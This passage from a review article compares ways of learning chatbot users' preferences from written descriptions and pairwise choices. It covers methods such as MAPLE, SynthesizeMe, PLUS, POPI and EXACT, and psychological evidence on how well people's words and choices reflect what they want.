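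The study also included open questions in the style of GATE. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than pairwise ones. OPEN still did better because its weights predicted choices more accurately than GPT-4 did, but it cannot update those weights from open answers. A system that updated explicit weights from open answers might do better than either, and Handa and colleagues suggest building one. It would also need to ask better questions, since participants complained that the open ones were repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'".

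Participants also ranked the ten features themselves. These rankings predicted their choices less well than OPEN's weights did, even when Handa and colleagues converted the ranks into weights.

OPEN's main weakness is that GPT-4 fixes the list of features before the user answers anything, so no comparison can reveal a preference the list leaves out.

### MAPLE: a description first, then comparisons

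In MAPLE, the user speaks first. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, use the user's words as a starting belief and then refine it with comparisons:

P(ω | F_h, F_l) ∝ P(F_h | ω) · P(ω | F_l).

Here ω is a set of preference weights, F_l is what the user has written and F_h is the user's choices. The first factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. For the second, MAPLE prompts a language model several times to convert the text into weights. A set of weights is less plausible the farther it lies, on average, from the model's suggestions.

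For the tenant's sentence, the language model might suggest weights of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (4, 1). If the tenant then picks draft C over draft A, the probabilities of that choice under the three sets of weights are 0.67, 0.60 and 0.45, so MAPLE treats the first set as more likely than before. MAPLE therefore allows for mistaken descriptions, unlike the methods that take only a description. The user can also explain a choice in words, which MAPLE treats as further evidence.

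Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE only with simulated users. In one test, the users wanted routes on American road maps that suited their taste for qualities such as speed, safety and scenery. In the other, they directed a household robot in a small grid world. In the route test, an instruction plus a few comparisons predicted preferences better than comparisons alone, although the gap narrowed as comparisons accumulated. The instruction alone was almost enough to determine the direction of the weights, which barely changed as more comparisons were added. The comparisons seemed mainly to correct the size of the weights.

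Only the direction affects which answer ranks first, so this result suggests that words are nearly sufficient for finding the best answer when the instructions are unusually complete, as they were here. One asked for routes that were "safe and scenic, with a moderate focus on speed and low importance on time", which comes close to listing the weights. A more conversational version described a family drive in the countryside but still covered all four qualities, which is more detail than most people would give about what they want in a letter.

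The language model could also badly misread an instruction. In the household test, with five comparisons per user, Mahmud and colleagues measured how much worse the robot behaved than it would have with the true weights. The shortfall was 1.40 with comparisons alone and 0.67 when Mistral-7B, a small open model, interpreted the instructions. It was 3.90 with GPT-4o-mini, because that model inferred very wrong weights for some instructions and five comparisons were too few to correct them. The problem did not show up in prediction accuracy, which was 83% with GPT-4o-mini and 82% with comparisons alone.

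Users can also tell MAPLE that a question was too hard, and a language model then tries to avoid similar ones. In the route test, the simulated users could answer about 64% of all questions but only 43% of those MAPLE selected for uncertainty. When a language model screened the questions first, the figure rose to 58%.

### From choices to a readable profile

Other methods start with choices and write the description for the user. *RLPF* (2024) reports that a language model not trained for this task sometimes copies the user's history or invents details, such as a liking for *The Godfather* when the film wasn't in the history. RLPF trains the model by rewarding summaries that help another model predict what the user does next. The three methods below apply a similar standard to chatbots, judging a profile by how well it helps predict the user's choices.

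SynthesizeMe does this without training a model for each user. The user's choices don't include reasons, so a language model infers them. Given two answers, the model predicts which one the user picked and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this for ten rounds with random subsets of the user's choices, then keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices it held back. The model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. Finally, SynthesizeMe repeats the predictions with the persona in the prompt to select a few past choices to include as examples.

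*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tested the method on real choices by PRISM participants and users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The method is designed for users who have made about 5 to 15 choices. The table shows how many further choices Llama 3.3 70B predicted correctly.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
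|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Running notes, like ChatGPT's memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Example choices only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and example choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The whole gain came from the examples. Personas helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B more when it wrote them using instructions the researchers had optimized with the larger model. On Chatbot Arena, these personas raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%, and examples raised it to 61.6%. The margins of error there are about four points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. A 70B reward model trained on everyone's choices, with no personal information, did better than any of these prompts, scoring 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM.

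PLUS trains the summary writer. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, pair it with a reward model that reads the summary z before scoring an answer. When a user has picked answer A over answer B, the loss is

−log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)).

The reward model learns to reduce this loss, and the summary writer gets a higher reward when the loss is smaller. Training alternates between the two. In a test where artificial users wanted to read about either cats or dogs, an untrained writer sometimes recorded that the user liked short, factual statements, while the trained writer recorded that the user was interested in cats.

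On PRISM, PLUS used five of a participant's conversations to predict the choices in a sixth. It predicted 62.9% correctly, compared with 59.8% for a single reward model used for everyone. A reward model given the participants' own survey ratings of what mattered to them, such as factuality and creativity, got 62.6%. On this evidence, a summary inferred from conversations predicted choices about as well as the users' own ratings did.

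Nam and colleagues also gave PLUS summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and had them predict the choices of PRISM participants who weren't in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.1% with the summaries, while GPT-4.1's was 74.4% with or without them. When GPT-4o used the summaries to write answers, a reward model that relied on the survey ratings preferred them to GPT-4o's ordinary answers 72% of the time. A reward model of this kind predicted only 62.6% of real choices, so this result is weak evidence that the participants would have preferred them too.

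POPI needs only four or eight choices from a user. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a summary writer while the model that answers the user's prompts stays fixed. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c, a rejected answer y_r and a summary z, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_c | x, z) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x, z) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ),

where π is the answering model, π_ref is a reference copy that doesn't see the summary, and β scales the result. A summary does well if it makes the chosen answer more likely by a larger factor than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues show that minimizing the average loss favours summaries that carry information about the choice beyond what the prompt already provides. A statement that is true of every user, such as "likes clear answers", carries none. In an optional second stage, the answering model trains on the finished summaries.

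The main tests used simulated users from the datasets that Singh and colleagues built for FSPO. GPT-4o judged the answers against each user's hidden persona. The table shows win rates over unpersonalized answers without the second stage:

| Added to the prompt | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's choices, about 3,000 tokens | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| An untrained summary, about 530 tokens | 47% | 58% | 39% |
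| A POPI summary, 53 to 321 tokens | 64% | 81% | 55% |

For explanations, POPI condensed 3,175 tokens of choices into 53. Short summaries by the untrained writer won only 48% of the time, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. But users in that dataset differed only in which of five educational levels suited them, so a phrase like "simple definitions" captures most of a user's preference. POPI helped much less with role-play, where users had detailed personalities. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the role-play answers from POPI summaries, it won only 38% of the time, so the summaries made its answers worse.

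Raw choices did poorly in the POPI test, although example choices produced the whole gain for Llama 3.3 70B in the SynthesizeMe test. The models probably explain much of the difference. POPI's answering model had only 3 billion parameters and received every choice, while SynthesizeMe gave a much larger model a selection of the choices.

### What the profile loses and what editing can restore

A profile written from choices can't contain more information about the user than the choices themselves. It helps when the answering model would struggle to use the choices directly. Chen and colleagues compared summaries with raw information on AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions with several kinds of information about each user. An answering model trained on the raw information favoured the right answer 74.6% of the time, versus 71.1% for one trained on POPI summaries. They suspect the summary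 writer had learned to drop details that the original answering model couldn't use.

Like any short description, a profile also contains little information about how the user weighs one quality against another. Example choices preserve some of that information, which may be why they helped more than personas.

A profile can also be too vague to describe anyone in particular. In one PLUS summary, a PRISM participant's preferences "lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", which would suit almost everybody. The SynthesizeMe paper compared its personas with the statements PRISM participants wrote about their wishes when they joined. GPT-4o-mini judged that personas from the 70B model matched the right participant's statement 56% of the time, but also matched a random participant's statement 46% to 47% of the time.

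Editing could restore some of what the profile loses. In the earlier example, a tenant picked a letter because it mentioned the broken boiler, and the system wrongly inferred that they liked formality. The tenant can delete "prefers formal letters" from a written profile and add "always mention the repairs I've asked for". Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but didn't test this. The benefit would depend on users reading the profile and spotting errors, and they would find little to correct in a sentence that fits everyone.

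An edit also works only if the model interprets the profile as the user does. POPI's summaries for the explanation task are almost entirely common English words. But when Chen and colleagues repeatedly alternated between training the summary writer and the answering model, the summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens, and the original answering model won only 17% of the time when given them. The two models had adapted to each other, so a user could not be sure what changing a sentence would do.

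Others can also read a written profile. If the answering model belongs to another company, that company receives the user's preferences in plain words, perhaps with personal details that the choices revealed. The user can remove those details first, which would be hard to do with a list of unlabeled numbers.

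## How well people's words and choices reflect what they want

Users can correct a written profile only if they know what they like. A choice between two outputs is a useful guide only if the user would want the same qualities again. A tenant using AI to draft letters might ask for short ones but keep picking long ones, or pick one letter on Monday and the other from the same pair on Thursday.

Researchers can't directly observe what a person really wants, so they compare one kind of evidence with another. For example, they test whether people's stated priorities predict their choices, or whether some of their choices predict the rest.

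### Older evidence from psychology and marketing

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, not by observing the real one, and they are right only when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible.

In one demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who read it thought it had increased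 the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage also predicted that it would increase the impact. Those students' mistake is closer to one a user might make when writing down a preference, because they were predicting their own reaction to a text.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they report that their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. They concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review was selective and that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect. Most of the findings also concern how people explain past choices, and a user can ask for a short letter without explaining any. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, nevertheless cite Nisbett and Wilson's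 1977 paper for the claim that most users struggle to put complex preferences into words. Their method uses a few dozen choices to infer how much weight to give attributes such as "emotional" and "concise".

The stocking study casts doubt on people's choices as well as their words. People favoured the right-hand pair because of its position, not any quality of the stockings, so a system that learned from their picks would have learned a false preference. Shuffling the options stops such a bias from consistently favouring one answer, but the bias still adds errors.

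*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so different questions can produce different preferences. In a Las Vegas casino, researchers offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first. Such reversals persisted when economists repeated the experiments with higher stakes and clearer instructions, and disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

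Choices can also exaggerate whichever quality seems most important. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme. If the same happens with letters, a tenant who cares most about brevity may pick draft A over draft B just because it is shorter. A system would then give brevity more weight than the tenant would if asked how much formality they would give up for it. Slovic doesn't treat either answer as the true preference. The argument applies mainly to complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, so it may matter less for choosing dinner than for writing a first letter to a landlord.

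Marketing researchers have compared stated and inferred preferences for decades. They can ask shoppers how much each product feature matters, or use conjoint analysis, which infers these weights from judgements of whole products. An early attempt to combine the two found that the stated weights alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences* (Srinivasan and Netzer) reports that an adaptive way of asking for weights predicted substantially better than existing methods for products with ten or more attributes. But *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Complex Products* (Park, Ding and Rao, 2007) found that a web-based "upgrading" method predicted better than the usual way of asking for weights.

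People can sometimes state useful weights for a product's features. But laptop shoppers see a list of features, and everyone can agree which laptop has the longer battery life. Chatbot users have no such list, and they may disagree about which of two letters is more polite.

### What PRISM participants said and what they rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with the answers they rated highly. Before talking to any model, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI model should be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then had about six conversations each, in which up to four models answered the opening message and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven attributes and 29,347 scored answers from 21 models. Participants rated answers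 rather than choosing between pairs, but any two different scores imply which answer they preferred.

Participants rated most attributes as important. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, and only one attribute, reflecting the participant's own values, averaged below 69. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each rating with the same person's average to see which attributes that person cared about more than others.

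They also measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey. For example, they counted numbers and capitalized words as a sign that an answer was factual and informative, and phrases such as "on the other hand" as a sign that it gave multiple viewpoints. The survey hadn't mentioned the other five, which included length.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) longer than average scored 5.6 points higher, with the other measured features and the model held constant. Relevance to the prompt was next, at 3.7 points. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and language typical of refusals or AI disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Longer answers often contain more information, so these results don't prove that people like length for its own sake.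 The models also dated from late 2023 and wrote under a length limit. Half of their answers had 57 words or fewer, and about 13% stopped in the middle of a sentence. People who use today's much wordier chatbots might well rate shorter answers higher.

In the main planned test, people who gave an attribute higher priority did not, on average, reward the matching text feature significantly more. For each standard deviation of extra priority, the reward for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature rose by only 0.09 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.30). The clearest exception was that people who rated helpfulness as more important gave somewhat more weight to relevance.

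The text features were poor measures of the attributes, so this result is not strong evidence that people don't know what they want. The count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer. The answer's length predicted this better.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on people's impressions. After each conversation, participants had rated how well the top answer did on every attribute. The researchers used ratings from one half of the participants to calculate how factual, creative and so on people found each model, then tested whether the other half's priorities predicted which models they liked. The average effect was 0.93 points, about ten times as large as with the earlier measure. Someone who cared especially about creativity tended to give higher scores to models that other people found creative.

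Overall model quality does not seem to explain the whole effect, although impressions of the 21 models were highly correlated across attributes, and a model that people find creative may be good at everything. When Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average effect fell to −0.06. After they removed what the seven impressions had in common, an effect of 0.29 remained. Some of the advantage over text features may still come from averaging many people's impressions, which removes noise that affects the measurement of any single answer.

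This means a statement such as "I want factual answers" can be true and still be of little use to a personalization system that measures factuality badly. The researchers' word counts failed in this way, and PAD's network might too if it misread "polite". The impression scores describe models, not individual answers, so they could help a service decide which model should write the letter, but they can't rank four drafts by the same model.

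The reasons people gave for their choices followed a similar pattern. Participants rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice of the top answer. These ratings were much more strongly associated with how well they thought the answer did on that attribute (a standardized association of 0.55) than with measured features such as length (0.05). Someone may correctly report choosing an answer because it seemed informative without knowing that its length made it seem so. However, participants gave the two ratings together, so the stronger association may partly reflect similar answers to similar questions.

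### When people asked for something specific

Participants also wrote comments after each conversation, typically about 25 words long. Chen and colleagues searched these for requests about length, using phrases such as "too long" or "more detail". They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

These requests predicted how participants rated answers in other conversations. If someone asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations, and never for a longer one, the reward they gave to length was about 1.2 points lower, which would bring the average of 5.6 down to about 4.3. Requests for longer answers predicted a higher reward. The relationship was weaker, but still clear, when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. How participants prioritized the seven attributes relative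 to each other didn't predict the weight they gave to length.

A manual check of a sample of the comments suggested that the search rules had found only about a fifth of all requests about length, and that about a quarter of their matches were wrong. Such errors often hide a real relationship, but they can also exaggerate one.

Oddly, requests didn't predict the weight on length in the same conversation. Perhaps people complained about length when every answer was too long, so they had no short answer to favor. These people were reacting to answers they had just read, so the result supports letting users add a sentence after a disappointing draft more than asking them to describe their tastes in advance.

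### Why six conversations are too few

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a person's ratings reveal a stable taste. They randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves, estimated how much the person rewarded each feature in each half, and compared the two estimates. If a few conversations were enough, people who strongly rewarded length in one half would also do so in the other. The average correlation across features was only 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

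People's tastes can still differ even though the correlation is low. When Chen and colleagues analyzed all participants together, they found stable differences between people in the weights of five features, especially length. The average weight on length was 0.23, measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, so weights typically ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. This evidence depends on a particular statistical model, because a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the differences for length.

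Differences in preference can be detectable across a large group but hard to detect from any one person's choices. As a simplified example, suppose 1,400 tenants each choose six times between a short letter and a long one. Half pick the short letter 60% of the time, and the other half pick it 40% of the time. If all the tenants were indifferent, the number of short letters each one picked would have a variance of 1.5. With these two groups the variance is 1.8, a difference that 1,400 people are enough to detect. But someone who guessed each tenant's group from their six choices would be right only 68% of the time. The number of short letters a tenant picked in the first three choices would have a correlation of just 0.11 with the number in the last three.

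The PRISM data are noisier than this. Chen and colleagues simulated participants whose tastes differed by as much as their model estimated, and split the simulated conversations in the same way. For length, the two halves had a correlation of 0.044, which means that noise contributed about 22 times as much variance to the estimated weights in each half as stable taste did. If the variance from noise is inversely proportional to the number of conversations, stable taste would explain half of the variance after around 65 conversations. This is a rough estimate, but few people would have that many conversations to set up a chatbot.

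Some of the noise comes from the small number of answers, which differed in many ways at once, and some comes from real changes in what people want. A person's weight on length varied between conversations about as much as the average weight varied between people. Length mattered more when the topic was controversial or the prompt was long. PReF, LoRe and VRF use the same weights for all of a user's prompts, so they treat some of these changes as error.

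Finally, Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers each participant would score higher. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. They then added different kinds of personal information, or improved the shared model instead:

| Change to the shared model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add requests in comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
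| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add similarity to the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Add importance ratings, with others' impressions of the models | +0.02 |
| Add feature weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add reasons the person gave for other choices | −0.17 |
| Add importance ratings, with the text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
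| Use a more flexible shared model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Only the comments produced a statistically significant gain, and with this many comparisons even that could be luck. The gain is an average over everyone, including the many people whose comments contained no request that the rules could find, so it may have been larger for those who did ask for something. A better model of what people have in common helped much more than either people's words or their past ratings. This agrees with Eldagla and colleagues' earlier finding that personal deviations added nothing reliable on PRISM.

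The weights fitted to a person's own ratings improved predictions of the scores, but not of which answer scored higher. The weights may have captured how strongly the person reacts to certain features without changing which answer came first.

### Sixty readers and their literary tastes

People may disagree more about fiction and poetry than about answers to everyday questions. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued in a text, such as an original style or a gripping plot. Each person then read 100 pairs of extracts of about 150 words and chose one from each pair. Three people judged each set of pairs, and their agreement was only slightly above chance, averaging 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

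Chung and colleagues trained a separate model on each reader's choices. With 90 choices for training, the best type of model predicted 75.8% of the remaining ones. A pooled model predicted 67.7% of the choices made by the majority of the three readers. The difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of the benefit of personalization, because the two models were predicting different things.

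The scoring also favoured the personal models. Each was tested on only ten pairs, and Chung and colleagues scored it after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. A model that guessed at random, independently in every round, would average 74% this way. The rounds weren't independent, so the real advantage was smaller, but it could still be large. The pooled model benefited less because each of its tests had 200 pairs, so chance affected its scores less.

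Logistic regression, a simpler method that didn't pick its best round in this way, predicted about 62% of a reader's choices after training on 90 of them. Compared with that, readers' stated tastes predicted their choices quite well. OpenAI's o4-mini model predicted 61% of choices from a reader's survey answers and demographic details alone. It also predicted 61% from a profile that SynthesizeMe had written from 90 choices, and did no better with both. A method that used the survey to adjust a shared set of weights predicted 63% of the choices of readers who weren't in its training data.

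Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences had limited use, which is fair if 75.8% is the standard. But a few minutes of survey questions did about as well as 90 choices did with the simpler methods. Neither result shows how much of the accuracy came from individual preferences. With no information about the readers, o4-mini predicted the majority's choices about as well as the trained pooled model did. Its 61% accuracy for individuals may therefore come mostly from predicting what readers generally like.

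### Whether people make the same choice twice

No method can predict choices reliably if people wouldn't repeat them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want models to use remembered information about them, includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first called one answer only slightly better, and the researchers excluded such comparisons when testing their reward models.

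Someone who picks the answer they really prefer 80% of the time, independently each time, would repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2²). As calculated earlier, finding the best of 20 answers with that error rate takes about 16 ideal questions instead of five. This inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict the person's choices. If every choice were equally uncertain, even a perfect model would be right only 80% of the time. If some choices were firm and the rest were coin tosses, with the same 68% repeated overall, the limit could be as low as 68%. The accuracies of 60% to 78% that different teams reported on PRISM may therefore be closer to the maximum than they look, though PRISM participants may be more or less consistent than these ten.

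Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. But the result is a useful contrast with simulated users. Singh and colleagues added detail to theirs until the simulated users were about as consistent as someone who repeats 97% of choices. A method tuned on such users may give too much weight to a real person's first few choices.

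Some of the ten may really have changed their minds over the three days. That matters little for a method like UserAlign, which looks for one good answer now, but it is a problem for a system that saves weights for later. Written preferences may change too. PRISM participants rated their priorities only once, so Chen and colleagues couldn't test whether they would have given the same ratings a week later.

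### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Even a consistent choice may not help the user achieve their goal. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a test with 45 students who used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words for an exam. A language model wrote pairs of mnemonics for the words. A mnemonic for "benevolent" might link it to the similar-sounding "benefit" and mention a kind boss who gives employees benefits. After a wrong answer, the app showed one mnemonic from the pair and asked the student to rate it from 1 to 5. After a correct answer, it showed both and asked which would help more. The app also counted how many attempts students needed to learn the word with each mnemonic.

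The students' pairwise choices agreed with their ratings for 68% of the mnemonic pairs. But the higher-rated mnemonic led to faster learning only 51% of the time, and the chosen one did so only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual students' ratings also had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how many attempts they then needed.

The 41% comes from just 59 pairs, so it doesn't show that students preferred the worse mnemonics. The number of attempts is also a crude measure of learning, and each pair had only a few judgements on average, so real agreement could be higher. Still, the results give no sign that students could tell which mnemonics would help them.

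None of the students wrote a description of what they wanted, so this is evidence only about choices and ratings. A description could at least have named the goal. A tenant can write that the letter has to get the boiler fixed, and a model can then use what it knows about persuading landlords. If the tenant only picks between drafts, the system learns only which one they like. But the tenant may also add bad advice to the description, such as a request to threaten the landlord, and the students might have described the wrong kind of mnemonic. The researchers trained their model on choices and ratings as well as how well students learned, because an effective mnemonic can also be bizarre or offensive.

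### Better questions and better pairs

The PRISM survey's questions were arguably too vague to test written preferences fairly. Hardly anyone would say that factual answers are unimportant, and participants couldn't use a slider to ask for "under 80 words". When they asked for something specific, what they wrote did predict their ratings.

PRISM participants also wrote, in their own words, what they wanted from an AI, but Chen and colleagues only measured how closely each answer resembled this text. An answer can obey "keep it brief" without resembling those words. They didn't test using the text as an instruction, as a chatbot would. Nam and colleagues did gain about three percentage points on PRISM by giving the importance ratings to a trained reward model. Chen and colleagues had a different baseline and different test data, so the results don't directly conflict, but the gain may depend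 on having a weak shared model to improve on.

Even specific questions don't fully capture what people want. In the test of OPEN, people's rankings of ten concrete features predicted their choices less well than weights inferred from comparisons.

Someone who favours comparisons can object that six conversations are very different from a well-designed series of pairs. PRISM participants wrote about whatever they liked, and the answers they rated differed in length, content, tone and quality at once. A system designed to learn what length a user prefers could show the same letter in a long and a short version. Real people also benefited from making only 5 to 20 choices in the UserAlign and PReF tests.

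Both methods had an easier task than recovering a person's weights from six unrelated conversations. UserAlign only had to find one good answer to one prompt, and PReF started with ready-made features and tested its weights in the same session. Better pairs reduce the noise from comparing answers that differ in too many ways, but people can still choose differently three days later or want something different in their next request.

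## What each kind of input can express, and where it carries over

Even a user who knows exactly what they want and never picks the wrong letter can have preferences that one kind of input fails to convey. An input's expressiveness is the set of preferences it can single out, meaning that a user who wanted anything else would write or pick something different. It doesn't measure how easily users can convey those preferences. Text can express exact preference weights, since a tenant could write "brevity counts twice as much as formality", but hardly anyone knows their own weights. Choices between recipes could reveal a peanut allergy, but probably only after many more choices than the user would be willing to make.

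### Conditions, facts and limits

A user can write a condition such as "formal with clients, casual with friends" in six words, but a system that learns a single weight for formality from choices can't represent it. If half the user's letters go to clients and half to friends, the choices push the weight up and down equally. The weight ends up near zero, which suits neither group. The system could learn the condition if one of its features measured formality only in letters to clients, but its developers or earlier users would have had to supply that distinction.

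Users can also state facts in text. A tenant can write that the boiler broke on Monday, while a choice between drafts can convey this only if one of them mentions it. Users can also write instructions for requests they haven't made yet, such as "if I ask for travel advice, remember that I use a wheelchair", which can't be inferred from their choices between letters.

The gap between written preferences and pairwise choices is widest for absolute limits that rarely come up. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy chooses between recipes, and 1% of the recipes contain peanuts. Ten random pairs show the user 20 recipes, so the chance that at least one contains peanuts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If none do, the user makes the same choices as someone with the same tastes and no allergy. It takes 35 pairs to have an even chance of including a peanut recipe, and about 150 for a 95% chance.

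When a peanut recipe does appear, the user rejects it, but the two recipes probably differ in other ways too. Even if they differ only in the peanuts, and the system has a feature for peanuts, one rejection changes little. PReF's regression, with its penalty β set to 1, would give peanuts a weight of −0.4, which implies that the user would still pick the peanut version of an otherwise identical recipe 40% of the time. After ten such rejections, this would fall to 16%. A weighted sum also lets other qualities make up for any finite penalty on peanuts, so ruling peanuts out requires a penalty larger than everything else combined. Active query selection could find the allergy sooner, but only if the system already had a feature for peanuts, and for every other food that someone might need to avoid.

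A written limit works only if the user remembers to mention it, though a question from the model can help. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate users who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. One simulated user, who avoided spicy food, asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini discovered the preference with its third question, which was about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B needed five questions because it first asked about regional dishes and festivals. Neither model had to guess that spice was the problem. Across all the tasks, which included the game 20 Questions, four small models succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time, and they generally did worse when users had more hidden preferences.

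### Rates of exchange and tastes without a name

Pairwise choices are better than written preferences at showing how much of one good quality a user would give up for another. As with drafts A and B, the user doesn't have to put a number on the tradeoff, though their choices can overstate how much they value whichever quality is most prominent.

A user may also like something they have no word for, such as the rhythm of a paragraph or the mood of an image. If a learned feature tracks it, the user's choices can raise that feature's weight without anyone naming it. Examples of choices can also convey such tastes, which may be why they helped Llama 3.3 70B more than written personas did in the SynthesizeMe test. A user can refer to an example in a written preference, as in "make it sound like this letter", but the letter then conveys the taste in place of a description.

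### What more choices cannot add

More choices won't help if a system has no feature for what the user cares about. If it scores letters only on brevity and formality, two letters that match on both get the same reward under any set of weights, even if only one mentions the boiler. A version of PReF with six base functions will score many noticeably different letters alike.

Weighted sums also handle moderation badly. Suppose the pool gains a draft E, which scores 0.1 on brevity and 0.2 on formality, and the tenant likes it best because it isn't extreme in any way. No set of weights ranks E above all four other drafts. If both weights are positive, C beats E because it is shorter and more formal. A beats E if the tenant likes short, informal letters, B beats it if the tenant likes long, formal ones, and D beats it if both weights are negative. Further choices of E wouldn't change this. PAL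 can put E first because it scores answers by their distance from an ideal point. A tenant can also describe E in writing as "medium length, not too formal".

Methods that select from a pool are also limited to answers the model has already generated. UserAlign searched a pool of 20 dinner suggestions. If only 1% of the suggestions a model writes would delight a particular user, 20 independent suggestions include at least one of them about 18% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the peanuts. The rest of the time, even perfect questions would lead to something less good. UserAlign's varied pool improves the odds, but the model still has to generate the interests it covers. Like choices, a written request can't produce an answer that the model is unable to write, but it does change what the model generates, so almost every suggestion may have a quality that would otherwise be rare.

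### One person, different prompts

A preference learned from one prompt helps with another only if the user wants the same thing both times. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives examples of people whose preferences seem to change between prompts. One person chose the longer, more detailed summary of a post about a relationship, but the shorter summary of a post about a father's visit. Two opposite choices are weak evidence, since anyone who sometimes chooses at random will appear to change their mind. But the analysis of PRISM described earlier found that the weight a person gave to length varied considerably between conversations.

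Yu and colleagues' method, EXACT, turns choices into words and stores them separately for each prompt. It has a library of 42 attributes, including "Formal", "Vivid" and "Internet Slang". Suppose that, for an earlier prompt x, the user preferred answer y_w to answer y_l. EXACT looks for the set A of three attributes that maximizes

log π(y_w | x, A) − log π(y_l | x, A),

where π is the probability that the language model gives to an answer when the prompt ends with those attributes. The best set therefore contains the three words that most favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. There are 11,480 possible sets, so EXACT adds one attribute at a time and keeps the best at each step, which means testing only 123 combinations. When Yu and colleagues also tried every set, they found that this shortcut reached 90% to 97% of the highest possible score.

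For a new prompt, EXACT finds the most similar earlier prompt and reuses its attributes. A letter to a landlord might get "Formal, Concise, Direct" and a birthday message "Humor, Vivid, Emotion". Averaging the two would cause the same problem as using a single weight for clients and friends. Yu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that averaging over more prompts does not remove this kind of error. Users could read and correct the attributes, but they could not use them to express "never mention the rent", because the library has no attribute for it.

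Yu and colleagues tested EXACT on real people's choices, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three random samples of ten users. On PRISM, EXACT predicted 66% to 67% of choices, while the same models predicted 55% to 59% when given the user's earlier choices in their prompts. On a dataset of summaries, EXACT predicted 60% to 66%, and choosing attributes by similarity was 6.5 to 8.8 points more accurate than using one set of attributes for all of a user's prompts.

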